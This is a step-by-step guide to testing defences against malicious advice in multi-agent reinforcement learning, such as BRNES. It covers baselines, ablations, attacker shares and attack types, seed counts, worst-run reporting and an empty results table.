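The following procedure suits a group of agents that advise each other during training. It assumes the designer has already written a threat statement, which sets the largest share of attackers the system must withstand.

1. **Choose the baselines.** Run learning alone, advice without the defence, and advice with it. Add a simple existing defence, such as the median, to check that the new one is worth its complexity. Spend equal effort on tuning every method, and give them all the same advice budget.
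2. **Remove one component at a time.** For BRNES, this means runs that ask every agent instead of only neighbors, runs without noise, runs that replace the mean with the median, and runs that ask from the first visit.
3. **Vary the attacker share.** Begin with none and then a single attacker, which may do most of the damage. Continue in steps up to the limit in the threat statement, and include one share above it to see whether the system fails gradually or all at once.
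4. **Vary the attack.** Use random errors and constant lies as easy cases. Then let the attacker use everything the threat statement says it knows. Include an attacker that is honest until the others trust it, one that sends only false warnings, and one that keeps its lies within the normal spread. Tune the attack separately for each defence, since an attack designed for one method may be harmless to another.
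5. **Repeat with many seeds.** Give every method the same set of seeds, so that they face the same starting positions and can be compared run by run. If a method never fails in 10 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The limit falls to about 6% after 50 runs and 1.5% after 200.
6. **Report the worst runs.** Nine runs of 500 seconds and one of 5,500 have the same average as ten runs of 1,000. Give the median, the worst run and the share of runs that failed, along with the average.
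7. **Count steps, seconds and messages.** Steps show how well the agents move, while seconds also include the cost of the defence on a particular computer. Record physical harm as well if it matters. Ye and colleagues counted collisions with obstacles, and DA-RL's advantage over plain learning reached 25% on that measure, compared with 20% for steps.
8. **Test the final policy.** Turn off advice, exploration and learning, and let the agents perform the task. Da Silva and colleagues did this for 100 episodes after every 20 episodes of training, which also shows how quickly the policy improves.

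The treatment of failures and the time limit on episodes can both distort step counts. In the robot soccer tests of AdHocTD, beginners took long shots that rarely went in but scored quickly when they did. Their average time to score was short even though they lost most episodes, so a table of steps also needs a success rate. If attacked AdHocTD agents often reached the limit of 10,000 steps in the medium BRNES grid, a lower limit would have lowered their average.

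A test of advice should also count only the honest agents' steps and end the episode when all the honest agents have finished. In the BRNES task, an episode ends only when every agent has reached the goal, so a malicious agent could ruin the result by standing still, whatever advice it gave.

The table below has room for the main results. Each row should use the same task, number of training steps and set of seeds.

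| Method | Attack | Attacker share | Steps to goal, median | Steps to goal, worst run | Training time (s) | Final success, advice off | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | None | 0% | | | | | |
| Advice, no defence | None | 0% | | | | | |
| Advice, full defence | None | 0% | | | | | |
| Advice, no defence | Simple | One agent | | | | | |
| Advice, full defence | Simple | One agent | | | | | |
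| Advice, no defence | Adaptive | Planned limit | | | | | |
| Advice, simple defence | Adaptive | Planned limit | | | | | |
| Advice, full defence | Adaptive | Planned limit | | | | | |
| Full defence minus one component | Adaptive | Planned limit | | | | | |
| Advice, full defence | Adaptive | Above the limit | | | | | |

"Failed" needs a definition before the first run, such as a final success rate below 90%. Any row with worse results than the first shows negative transfer. The second and third rows show how much the defence worsens performance when every agent is honest, and the training times can be used in the break-even formula. If learning alone gives better results than the full defence both with and without attackers, the agents should not take advice.
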